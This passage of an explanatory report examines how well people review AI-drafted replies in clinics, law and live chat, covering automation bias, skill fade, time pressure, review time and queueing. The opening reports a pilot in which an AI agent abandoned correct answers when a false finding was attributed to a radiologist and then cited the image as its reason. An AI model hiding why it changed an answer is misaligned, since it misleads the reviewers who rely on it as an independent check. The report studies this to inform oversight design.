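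Replacing the second human reviewer with an AI might not solve the problem. Roy and colleagues asked AI agents 20 yes/no questions about medical images, then showed them a false finding. When the finding came from an image analysis tool, Claude Opus 5 abandoned 1 of its 13 correct answers. When the same finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, it abandoned 10. In most of those cases, its explanation cited the image as the reason for the wrong answer, so a reader would see no sign that the agent had changed its answer.

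The pilot can't show that the word "radiologist" caused the difference, because the agent had to request the tool's finding but received the radiologist's without asking. Still, an AI that checks notes after a doctor has signed them might also defer to the doctor, so a hospital should test for this before counting the AI as an independent check.

### The skill that review needs can fade

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a deeper problem in industrial control rooms and similar settings. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person has to monitor the machine, which is tiring and which people do badly, and step in when something unusual happens. But they no longer practise the ordinary work that kept their skills sharp. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need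 more training than before, because they intervene rarely and in the hardest cases.

The same could happen to a doctor who edits replies instead of writing them. To notice that a draft omits advice to go to the emergency department, she has to judge for herself what the patient needs. She used to practise this with every message, but now she can approve most drafts without it. A trainee who starts with AI drafts may never learn to do it well.

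Claims that clinicians lose skills this way are more common than measurements. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, for example, lists weakened skills among the dangers of automation complacency but gives no data. The best-known measurement comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. It also measured a visual and manual skill, which may fade differently from the judgement needed to review a text.

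### Which explanations hold for LLM text

Most of this evidence predates LLMs or comes from other kinds of software.

| Explanation | Where researchers found it | Support from work with LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention drifts from a steady system | Flight simulation | Carried over |
| People miss rare errors | Visual search, baggage screening, radiology | Carried over |
| A suggestion replaces the reader's judgement | Mammography | Experiments by Chanda and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues |
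| Fluent text is hard to check | Diagnosis, for the cost of checking | Rahdari and colleagues observed skimming but did not measure missed errors |
| Reviewers rely on each other | Cockpits, visual search | Court cases, and a pilot with AI agents |
| Skills fade | Colonoscopy | Carried over |

Divided attention and rarity probably explain little of why physicians missed errors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. The physicians had no competing task, and errors were far more common than the 1% at which Wolfe's searchers did so badly. More likely, a plausible reply kept the physicians from working out their own, or finding the errors took more thought than they gave the task.

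Some reviewers might have missed the ketoacidosis even without an AI draft. A comparison group that answered the same messages from scratch would show how much of the failure came from the AI's text.

Testing how much distraction and the rarity of errors add to the number of errors physicians miss in a real inbox would take a long time. If 2% of drafts contained a planted error, each physician would have to review about 200 drafts to encounter four errors.

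## What does time pressure do to checking?

Steven Feldman, the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, said he "didn't have the time" to check his citations at a library. A doctor with a full inbox might say the same. Time pressure could make reviewers accept more of what the AI writes, or leave them sensing that something is wrong without time to work out what is right. Experiments give mixed evidence for the first effect and clearer evidence for the second, though the evidence for the second comes from people solving puzzles.

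### An assistant that was secretly wrong

The largest direct test is a working paper by Shaw and Nave (2026), *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, all preregistered, meaning they committed to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each person answered seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

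People with access to the assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, could chat with it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory without a time limit, and 238 of them had the assistant. Those 238 consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

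The 79.8% figure overstates how much people deferred to the assistant, because many would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It covers all the puzzles, including those where people never opened the chat. If the assistant affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, wrong advice lowered accuracy on those by about 27 percentage points.

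Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although the assistant was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. The assistant still helped on balance, because correct advice raised scores more than wrong advice lowered them. With half of the assistant's answers wrong, people with access scored about 51% on average.

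### What a 30-second limit changed

In Study 2, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. Everyone could use the assistant on all but one randomly chosen puzzle, which measured how they did alone.

| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted the assistant | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Correct advice followed, when consulted | 80.3% | 67.4% |
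| Wrong advice followed, when consulted | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy without the assistant | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy of frequent users with correct advice | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy of frequent users with wrong advice | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but it didn't make them consult the assistant more or follow more of its wrong answers. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports that reliance "remained strong", which is consistent with these figures. People followed correct advice less often under the time limit, which may be partly because some opened the chat and then ran out of time. The researchers counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.

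Shaw and Nave conclude from a pooled analysis of all three studies that time pressure increased "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They took the puzzles on which people had consulted the assistant and it was wrong, and sorted the responses into three groups. The shares without the time limit are approximate because they are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

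| Response to wrong advice | No time limit, pay or feedback | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | About 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | About 18% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong | About 6% | 13.8% |

Under time pressure, the share of people who followed wrong advice rose by only about 4 percentage points. Among those who rejected it, the share who solved the puzzle fell much more, from about three quarters to under a third. The paper's test appears to compare people who followed the wrong advice with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle, so the result can look like more surrender when people are just as willing to reject the advice but worse at solving the puzzle themselves. The paper doesn't explain why 80% followed wrong advice under time pressure in this analysis but 72.3% did in Study 2's own results. The two analyses may have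 treated missed deadlines differently.

If the same holds for drafts, a hurried doctor might notice that a reply about stomach viruses doesn't fit the child's symptoms, but not have time to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis. She would edit the draft and still send a wrong message.

A correct assistant was also most useful to people in a hurry. Under the time limit, people who consulted it often and received correct advice got 71.3% right, compared with 32.6% for people who did the puzzle without it. The comparison is rough because people chose how often to consult the assistant, but it shows why someone under pressure would want to rely on an AI that is usually right.

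### Paying people to be right

Study 3 tested whether people check more carefully when they have a reason to. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The rest received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

Pay and feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of the correct advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

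Even with pay and feedback, participants followed most of the wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, but their accuracy without the assistant rose more, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points with pay and feedback and 12 points without. These gaps are imprecise because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign in them that the harm shrank.

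Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately. This matters because an employer can reward accuracy more easily than it can give feedback. Participants learned within seconds when they had trusted a wrong answer, while a doctor who sends a bad draft may never find out.

All three studies tested lay people on puzzles, so they are limited evidence about professional review. A doctor knows much more about blood pressure than most participants knew about trick questions, and she may take more care when a patient could come to harm. The assistant was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a tool in a clinic is likely to be. Shaw told Dolan that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

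### Pathologists against a countdown

Time pressure had a smaller effect on professionals in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that used an AI image reader rather than an LLM. Twenty-eight participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had 10 seconds per image for half of the images and no time limit for the rest.

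The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been correct without the AI switched to the wrong side, matching the AI's error. Nineteen of these switches happened with the time limit and 19 without it. With 280 estimates in each condition, the true rates could still differ by about 4 percentage points in either direction.

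The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often participants gave in to wrong advice. Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the AI, because a pathologist who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give one estimate above 25% and one below it even without advice.

The time limit made participants rely slightly more on the AI, and the difference was statistically significant. On average, they moved 54% of the way from their own earlier estimate to the AI's figure with the limit, compared with 48% without it. For example, a pathologist who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would settle at about 31% with the limit and 30% without it.

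Rosbach and colleagues also report that the wrong switches left estimates off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread within both, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants did better with the AI even when rushed. Their average error was 12.2 points with the AI and a time limit, and 13.6 points with neither. But everyone used the AI in the second round, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

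A 10-second countdown is also artificial. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel rushed by the number of cases waiting, not by a time limit on each one. Their first report on the experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, adds that participants saw no clinical background for the cases and may have been less diligent than they are at work.

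### Whether the advice comes first

Earlier studies of time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automated aids when rushed and another in which they relied less. The difference may depend partly on when people see the advice.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had online workers choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following a set of rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation along with the case, while others had to answer before they saw it. The researchers measured overreliance as how often people gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or only second best.

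In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers on the screen. Among those who saw the recommendation first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who started without timers kept working at about their timed pace after the timers were removed again. Practice could explain some of this speed. But if it is an effect of time pressure, a doctor who learns to skim during a busy week might keep skimming in a quiet one.

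To avoid this carry-over, Swaroop and colleagues ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people had either timers throughout or no timers. This time, time pressure significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the recommendation first. Under pressure, they also relied on wrong or second-best advice more than people who had to answer before seeing the recommendation, but they were faster and about equally accurate overall.

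Reviewing an AI draft resembles the version in which the advice comes first, because the doctor usually reads the draft before she has thought of her own reply. In the puzzle experiments, people had to spend some of their 30 seconds opening the chat and reading the answer, so ignoring the assistant could save them time. A doctor who rejects a draft, however, has to write a reply herself. Time pressure may therefore push her towards accepting the AI's text more than it pushed Shaw and Nave's participants.

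This is an inference, since nobody seems to have given clinicians or lawyers LLM drafts with planted errors and varied how long they had to review them. Researchers could easily adapt the simulation by Biro and colleagues to do this, by giving one group of physicians two minutes per message and another group as long as they wanted.

### How much clinicians say they check

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed clinicians about how much they check AI output in their normal work. The survey covered 126 staff at a teaching hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Fifty-six of them used an LLM tool for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly ChatGPT and mostly for referral letters and discharge documents. The survey did not record which versions.

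These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the outputs line by line before adding them to the patient's record. Nearly two thirds had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected.

They probably check a smaller share of outputs than they report, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. But they may still have skimmed the outputs they didn't check line by line, and the survey doesn't show that any of these outputs entered the record unchanged.

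Stoiacovici and colleagues caution that the figure could mean either that users have become complacent or that they know which documents tend to contain errors and concentrate on those. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong, and each skips 300. The first skips drafts at random, so about 15 of the skipped drafts are wrong, while the second is good at picking out safe drafts and skips perhaps 3 wrong ones. Both would truthfully report checking 70%, so someone would have to audit the drafts each doctor skipped to tell them apart.

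Users with more trust in the tools checked less. Those who had encountered a serious error checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had not. As with the Indian law students who had encountered fabricated citations, finding an error may have led users to check more, or checking more may have led them to find errors. The survey didn't measure whether users checked less when they were busy, so it can't show how much of the unchecked 30% is due to time pressure.

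### When skimming is rational

Checking every line isn't always the best use of a professional's time. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to an AI can be reasonable when it is more accurate than the person, and Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) adds that the difficulty is knowing when this is the case. A simple cost-benefit rule shows what the answer depends on. A check is worth making if

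$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where *p* is the probability that the draft contains an error, *d* is the probability that the check would catch it, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check. To compare the two sides, the loss and the cost have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of work.

Suppose an error would do as much harm as losing 500 minutes of work, and a check catches 80% of errors. If 2% of drafts contain an error, checking a draft is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 minutes. If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.5%, the same check is worth only 2 minutes.

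A reviewer who follows this rule may let more errors through after the AI improves. Suppose the check takes 3 minutes. At an error rate of 2%, she checks every draft and 0.4% of them go out wrong. At 0.5%, she stops checking and 0.5% go out wrong. Under the rule this is still a good trade, since she saves 3 minutes per draft and the increase in errors is equivalent to losing only half a minute per draft. This can happen even if her attention doesn't drift and she stays as good at spotting rare errors.

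Under the rule, a quick look can also be better than a full check. Suppose errors are again in 2% of drafts, the first minute of reading catches half of them, and another seven minutes would raise this to 80%. The first minute prevents a loss worth 5 minutes on average, but the next seven prevent a loss worth only 3, so only the first minute is worth spending.

Under time pressure, a doctor may be right to check less, even if she is as careful as ever. If forty patients are waiting for replies, each minute she spends on one message delays the others. When a minute of her time is worth twice as much as usual, a check that was worth 8 minutes is worth only 4.

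But 500 minutes is about one working day, which might be a reasonable value for a minor harm such as an unnecessary appointment. A missed blood clot is far worse, and if we value that harm at 50,000 minutes, the check is worth 200 minutes even when only 0.5% of drafts contain such an error. So a single standard for every draft is hard to defend. A doctor can reasonably skim a reply that confirms an appointment, but she should check one that tells a patient to keep taking amlodipine.

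To apply the rule, the reviewer has to estimate these numbers, and she is likely to set the error rate too low because she seldom hears about errors she missed. If she estimates 0.5% when the rate is 2%, she will skip checks that were worth making. She also has to guess how serious an error might be before finding it. For example, a message that seems to be about an upset stomach may describe ketoacidosis.

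### Who bears the loss

Even a reviewer who knows these numbers may check too little, because the check takes her time while the patient or client bears most of the loss from a missed error. Suppose only 50 of the 500 lost minutes fall on the doctor, for example because she has to deal with a complaint. At an error rate of 2%, the check then saves 8 minutes on average across everyone affected, but only 0.8 minutes of the doctor's own time. If the check takes 3 minutes, the patient would want her to do it, but she would save time by skipping it.

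Most professionals care about their patients and clients, so few would count only their own losses. But because patients and clients bear part of the loss from a missed error, reviewers have a reason to hurry apart from fatigue or misplaced trust in the AI. Feldman, for example, avoided a trip to the library, and the court entered judgment against his client.

The payments in Study 3 narrowed this gap by penalizing participants for each wrong answer. An employer can widen it without meaning to. If a clinic counts how many replies a doctor sends each hour but not how many errors she removes, checking makes her look slower and she gets no credit for what she catches.

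## How much time does review take, and why does it not fit live chat?

Organisations usually adopt drafting tools partly to save staff time. If reviewing a draft thoroughly takes longer than writing the text unaided, the tool saves time only for people who don't review thoroughly. In live chat, the patient or client also has to wait while the reviewer checks each reply.

### When reviewing is quicker than writing

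Reviewing a draft takes less staff time than writing a reply if

$$R + V + p \times E < W$$

where *R* is the time to read the draft, *V* is the time to verify it, *p* is the probability that it needs editing, *E* is the time an edit takes, and *W* is the time to write the reply from scratch, including looking up the facts.

Suppose a doctor needs 240 seconds to write a reply. An AI draft takes her 45 seconds to read and 60 to verify, and 60% of drafts need an edit that takes 150 seconds. Review then takes 45 + 60 + 0.6 × 150 = 195 seconds on average, which saves her 45 seconds per message. But if verifying takes 90 seconds and 90% of drafts need editing, review takes 270 seconds, 30 more than writing the reply herself.

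The easiest way for her to get that time back is to stop verifying, which cuts the 270 seconds to 180. She has to read the draft to edit it, and if she skips an edit, she sends text she thinks is wrong. But nobody can tell from the sent message whether she checked the amlodipine against her visit note. Skipping verification also saves editing time, because she won't correct errors she doesn't find.

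A clinic that tracks only the time per message could mistake this for an improvement. The average would also fall to 180 seconds if better drafts reduced the share needing edits from 90% to 30% and the doctor still verified every one.

Better drafts can eliminate only part of the review time. In the slower example, a doctor who verifies every draft spends 135 seconds on each one, even if it is perfect.

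### What the Dartmouth study measured

Dartmouth said in a July 2026 press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. The underlying study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), did not measure how long either task takes.

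The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages and the clinicians' replies from a rural US health system. They used 144,000 of these conversations for training and built three test sets from the remaining 2,000, two with 300 messages and one with 100. Models drafted replies to the test messages, and an adapted version of Llama-3-8B compared each draft with a clinician's reply. It counted matching content as text the clinician could keep, missing content as text she would have to add, and surplus content as text she would have to delete.

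The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the themes of a good reply. Its drafts covered 43% of the content in the clinicians' replies, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched anything the clinicians had written. Seegmiller and colleagues use a score that combines the two figures to estimate that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25–26%.

Estimating editing time from this score requires more assumptions. The score weights additions and deletions equally, but a doctor can delete a surplus paragraph in a second and may need a minute to think of a missing question. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician who started from that draft would still have had to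 think of that question.

The score is also based on the assumption that a clinician would edit each draft until it matched the reply she would have written alone. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, that reply scored 24%, about the same as the best models. A doctor might accept a colleague's reply that differed from her own, and the oncologists in the Mass General Brigham study kept much of GPT-4's content. The score therefore probably overstates how much clinicians would edit, but the drafts may still need that much editing.

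The press release's claim about time is thus a plausible inference that needs testing. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that doctors would benefit substantially only if they edit less than 30% of a draft, and that writing from scratch may be quicker if they have to edit 75%. The team plans to measure editing time.

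### What happened when hospitals logged the time

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) measured reply times in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. For 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital saw a GPT-4 draft beside each patient message and could start their reply from the draft or from a blank page. The hospital's software logged the time they spent on 919 replies.

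| Median time | Started blank | Started from the draft and kept a substantial part | Started from the draft and kept little |
|---|---|---|---|
| From last viewing the message to starting the reply | 34 s | 53 s | 54 s |
| From starting the reply to sending it | 88 s | 74 s | 100 s |
| Total | 157 s | 153 s | 171 s |

The researchers counted a draft as substantially used if at least 10% of the words matched under their measure, and only 227 of the 919 replies met that threshold. In another 302, clinicians started from the draft but replaced nearly all of it. When clinicians substantially used a draft, they wrote faster but took longer to start, and the 4-second difference in total time could easily be chance.

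These figures don't show how long the clinicians would have taken without AI. The draft was on the screen even when they started from a blank page, so they may have spent some of the 157 seconds reading and rejecting it. They also chose when to use a draft, so the two groups of replies may have answered different kinds of message. Replies that kept a substantial part of the draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies started from a blank page. With drafts, clinicians therefore sent more text in the same time, which helps only if patients needed the extra words.

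US studies from the same period found small savings or none. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) studied physicians in San Diego. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported on a five-week pilot at Stanford. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a larger study in New York. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) covered clinicians and support staff.

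| Study | Setting | Result with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | 122 physicians, GPT-4 | Longer reading time, no change in reply time |
| Garcia and colleagues | Five-week pilot, GPT models | No change in reading, writing or overall reply time |
| NYU Tandon | Over 55,000 messages, October 2023 to August 2024 | Median of 331 s with a draft and 355 s without |
| *An AI-Powered Strategy* | 323 staff, GPT-4, August 2023 to July 2024 | 13 s saved on average, 3 s for clinicians and 23 s for support staff |

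In the New York result, staff appeared to save 24 seconds, or 7%, when they started from the draft, but they did so in only 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Averaged over all the messages, the saving is about 5 seconds each. If staff spent more than about 6 seconds looking at each draft they didn't use, they lost time overall. NYU Tandon reports that reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts offset the saving in many cases.

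Support staff may have saved more time than clinicians because their replies are easier to verify. A scheduler can confirm an appointment by looking at a calendar, while a doctor may have to read several notes to confirm a dose.

All these times include only the checking that the clinicians actually did. If they checked as poorly as the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, a thorough review would take longer than the logged times.

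### Why drafts can feel quicker than they are

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that measured time savings from AI drafts are inconsistent, but that many clinicians feel less burdened. In the Stanford pilot, scores for workload and emotional exhaustion improved even though reply times did not. Editing may be less tiring than writing from scratch, which helps a doctor with a full inbox. But work also gets easier when people check less, and a workload survey doesn't measure which of the two caused the improvement.

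People's own estimates of time saved are weak evidence too. The Romanian clinicians surveyed by Stoiacovici and colleagues thought AI saved them about 26 minutes of documentation a day, yet their documentation burden was not significantly different from that of similar colleagues who didn't use it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a small study of AI summaries of patients' records, staff called the tool helpful but wrote that preparing a chart took "about the same amount of time, maybe slightly less". One pointed out that they now had to proofread, which they hadn't needed to do when they wrote their own charts.

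The time clinicians now spend on messages also limits how much time drafts can save. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians handled up to 20 messages a day and spent 50 minutes a day in the inbox. Saving 13 seconds per message would save a clinician with 20 messages about 4 minutes. Burdick suggests that better drafts could save a busy clinician "an hour or two of work a day", but that would require a much larger inbox.

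Ambient scribes have better results. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, describes a randomized trial in which scribes cut the time spent on notes by about 22 minutes for every 8 hours of patient time. In a paediatric pilot, clinicians spent 2.8 fewer minutes on notes per appointment. A visit note takes longer to write than a short message, so there is more time to save.

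AI scribes don't always save time. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 116 emergency clinicians wrote some notes with AI and some without. They spent about 10 seconds longer editing the AI-assisted notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why a chat makes the delay worse

A doctor can review a portal message whenever she has time, but in a live chat the user is waiting for the reply. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant for questions about public services, takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Users found this acceptable but were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster answers.

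A reviewer reading at 240 words a minute, a typical adult speed, needs 50 seconds just to read a 200-word reply. In 10.7 seconds she could read about 43 words, with no time left to verify them.

Many chatbots make the wait feel shorter by streaming, which means showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest. The GOV.UK team is considering this, but would first have to redesign some of its automated safeguards. Streaming is even harder to combine with human approval, because a reviewer can't approve an answer before seeing all of it.

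Replies may also have to wait for a free reviewer. Suppose a service produces 120 replies an hour and each takes 90 seconds to review. That is three hours of work every hour. With three reviewers, the queue would grow whenever several replies arrived close together, and there would be no spare time to clear it, so the service needs at least four.

A standard formula for call centres, Erlang C, estimates the wait. It assumes that replies arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around the average, and that the next free reviewer takes the oldest reply. With *c* reviewers and *a* hours of work arriving per hour, the probability that a reply has to wait is

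$$P = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

and the mean wait, averaged over all replies, is *P* × *s* / (*c* − *a*), where *s* is the average review time. Here *a* is 3 and *s* is 90 seconds. With four reviewers, *P* is 0.51, so the mean wait is 0.51 × 90 / 1, or about 46 seconds. The total delay is this wait plus the review itself.

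| Reviewers | Replies that wait | Mean wait | Total delay per reply | Delay over ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 46 s | 136 s | 23 min |
| 5 | 24% | 11 s | 101 s | 17 min |
| 6 | 10% | 3 s | 93 s | 15 min |

Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but not the 90 seconds each review takes, so ten turns take at least 15 minutes longer than they would without review.

The wait also rises steeply when the service gets busy. If four reviewers received 150 replies an hour instead of 120, the mean wait would eventually reach about 5 minutes. Reviewers would then be under pressure to shorten each review, and the easiest way to do that is to skip verification.

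If each conversation has ten turns, 120 replies an hour amount to 12 conversations. With four reviewers, the service pays for 20 minutes of reviewer time per conversation, which removes much of the reason for using a chatbot.

The ninety-second estimate may also be too low. The next free reviewer may not have seen the earlier turns, and would have to read them to notice that the eighth reply contradicts something the patient said in the second turn. The service could assign one reviewer to each conversation, but she would have to sit idle while the patient types or follow several conversations at once.

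### What the delay does

In a medical consultation, each question depends on the last answer, so a reviewer can't approve the questions in one batch, and the delays add up. If a patient tells a chatbot about chest pain, the chatbot might ask when the pain started, whether it gets worse when he breathes in, and whether his leg is swollen. If the chatbot doesn't have enough information to advise calling an ambulance until its tenth reply, review delays that advice by 23 minutes.

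In a crisis chat, silence can be harmful. Someone who writes that she is thinking about suicide may take a two-minute gap to mean that nobody is there, and leave. A bad reply could hurt her too, so it isn't obvious that the service should send replies without review.

A person who asks a law firm how to respond to an eviction notice can probably wait two minutes for a reviewed answer. If she has to wait that long after every question, she may turn to a general-purpose chatbot whose answers no lawyer checks. The review meant to protect her from the firm's errors would then have exposed her to the chatbot's errors.

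Under the cost-benefit rule for checks, the value of review depends heavily on whether users leave. At the earlier figures of 2% errors, 80% caught and 500 minutes lost per missed error, checking ten replies prevents an average loss of 80 minutes. With four reviewers, the checks take 15 minutes of review and 23 minutes of the user's waiting time, so review is still worthwhile at a total of 38 minutes. But if the wait drives away one user in ten, and each of them loses help worth 500 minutes, the average total rises by 50 minutes to 88, and review does more harm than good.

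Review also fails this test if reviewers miss too many errors. If they catch only a third, as in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, ten checks save about 33 minutes, which is less than the 38 minutes they take even if nobody leaves.

The share of users who leave therefore matters to any service considering live approval. The GOV.UK tests don't show what that share would be for a crisis line or a clinic, because they involved much shorter delays and questions about topics such as tax and childcare.

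### Services that tried live approval

Koko, a free mental health service where people support each other, ran an early trial of AI-drafted replies. Its co-founder Rob Morris made the trial public in 2023. *Discord's Kokobot triggers an ethics controversy* describes how people answering other users' posts on the chat platform Discord could ask GPT-3 for a draft, then send, edit or discard it. Koko offered this option for 30,000 posts, and helpers accepted the offer about half the time.

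Morris said that response times in the trial fell by 50%, to "well under a minute", according to Gizmodo Australia. This doesn't show that review is fast enough for live chat, because the comparison was with people who wrote every message themselves. Reviewing a draft can easily be faster than writing one and still be much slower than using a chatbot without review. The drafts were also "kind words" in reply to posts, according to the press report in the AI Incident Database, and a short message of encouragement has few facts to verify, unlike advice about a blood pressure tablet.

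Koko shut the project down after a few days despite its speed, because it "felt kind of sterile", Morris told Gizmodo. Users had rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those written by people alone, but Morris wrote that simulated empathy feels "weird, empty". Critics questioned how well Koko had informed people that an AI was involved. Morris replied that users learned about it when they joined and that each message carried a disclaimer.

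Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, has an arrangement in which approval can take several minutes. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes Caddy, an AI assistant that helps advisers with questions about topics such as benefits, debt and energy bills. While helping a client, an adviser asks Caddy a question, and Caddy searches trusted websites and drafts an answer. A supervisor edits, approves or rejects the draft, and the adviser explains an approved answer to the client.

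In a pilot at six local offices, using Caddy with supervisor review cut response times from 10 minutes to 4. The 4 minutes include both generating and validating the answer, according to the *Caddy* page from DSIT, the UK government department that helped develop the tool. Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts without revision. Stanford Justice Innovation treats that 80% as an accuracy rate, but supervisors can miss errors, so the true accuracy may be lower.

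At four minutes per reply, review would add 40 minutes to a chat with ten replies, which is far too long. Caddy avoids this problem because the client talks to an adviser, who can keep the conversation going and ask for help only when needed. Even so, some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor. In 2025, Citizens Advice was exploring this for experienced advisers and hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that would need no further review. The government kept the supervisor's check in its plans for wider pilots, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*.

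### When a few minutes cost little

The objection to reviewing every reply before it is sent applies mainly to live conversation. Another two minutes of checking makes almost no difference to a patient who would already wait two days for an answer to a portal message. The doctor in the amlodipine example has time to open the patient's visit note, and the patient is better off waiting a few more minutes than getting a wrong answer.

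The same is true of documents that follow a conversation. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes a project that uses AI to draft letters recording what an adviser told each client of National Debtline, a debt advice service. The client already has the advice when the AI drafts the letter, so she isn't waiting while someone checks it.

The delay still matters for the clinic, because an extra minute per message adds up over hundreds of messages and makes later patients wait. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that patients sometimes use portals for urgent problems, and a two-day wait could be fatal for a child with ketoacidosis. The remedy is to find urgent messages sooner, because cutting the review from 90 seconds to 30 would barely shorten a two-day wait.

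## When can a person review, if not before every reply?

A service that can't hold every reply for approval has to decide what its users may receive unchecked. It can hold back only the advice, send answers immediately and correct them later, hold only the replies that look risky, or send everything and check a sample.

| Arrangement | What the user receives unreviewed | What a person checks |
|---|---|---|
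| Asynchronous oversight with advice held back | Questions about the problem | The advice, before the user gets it |
| Answer first, verify later | Every answer | Every answer, minutes or hours later |
| Escalation | Every reply that the software doesn't flag | The flagged replies, usually before they go out |
| Sampling | Everything | A share of the replies, afterwards |

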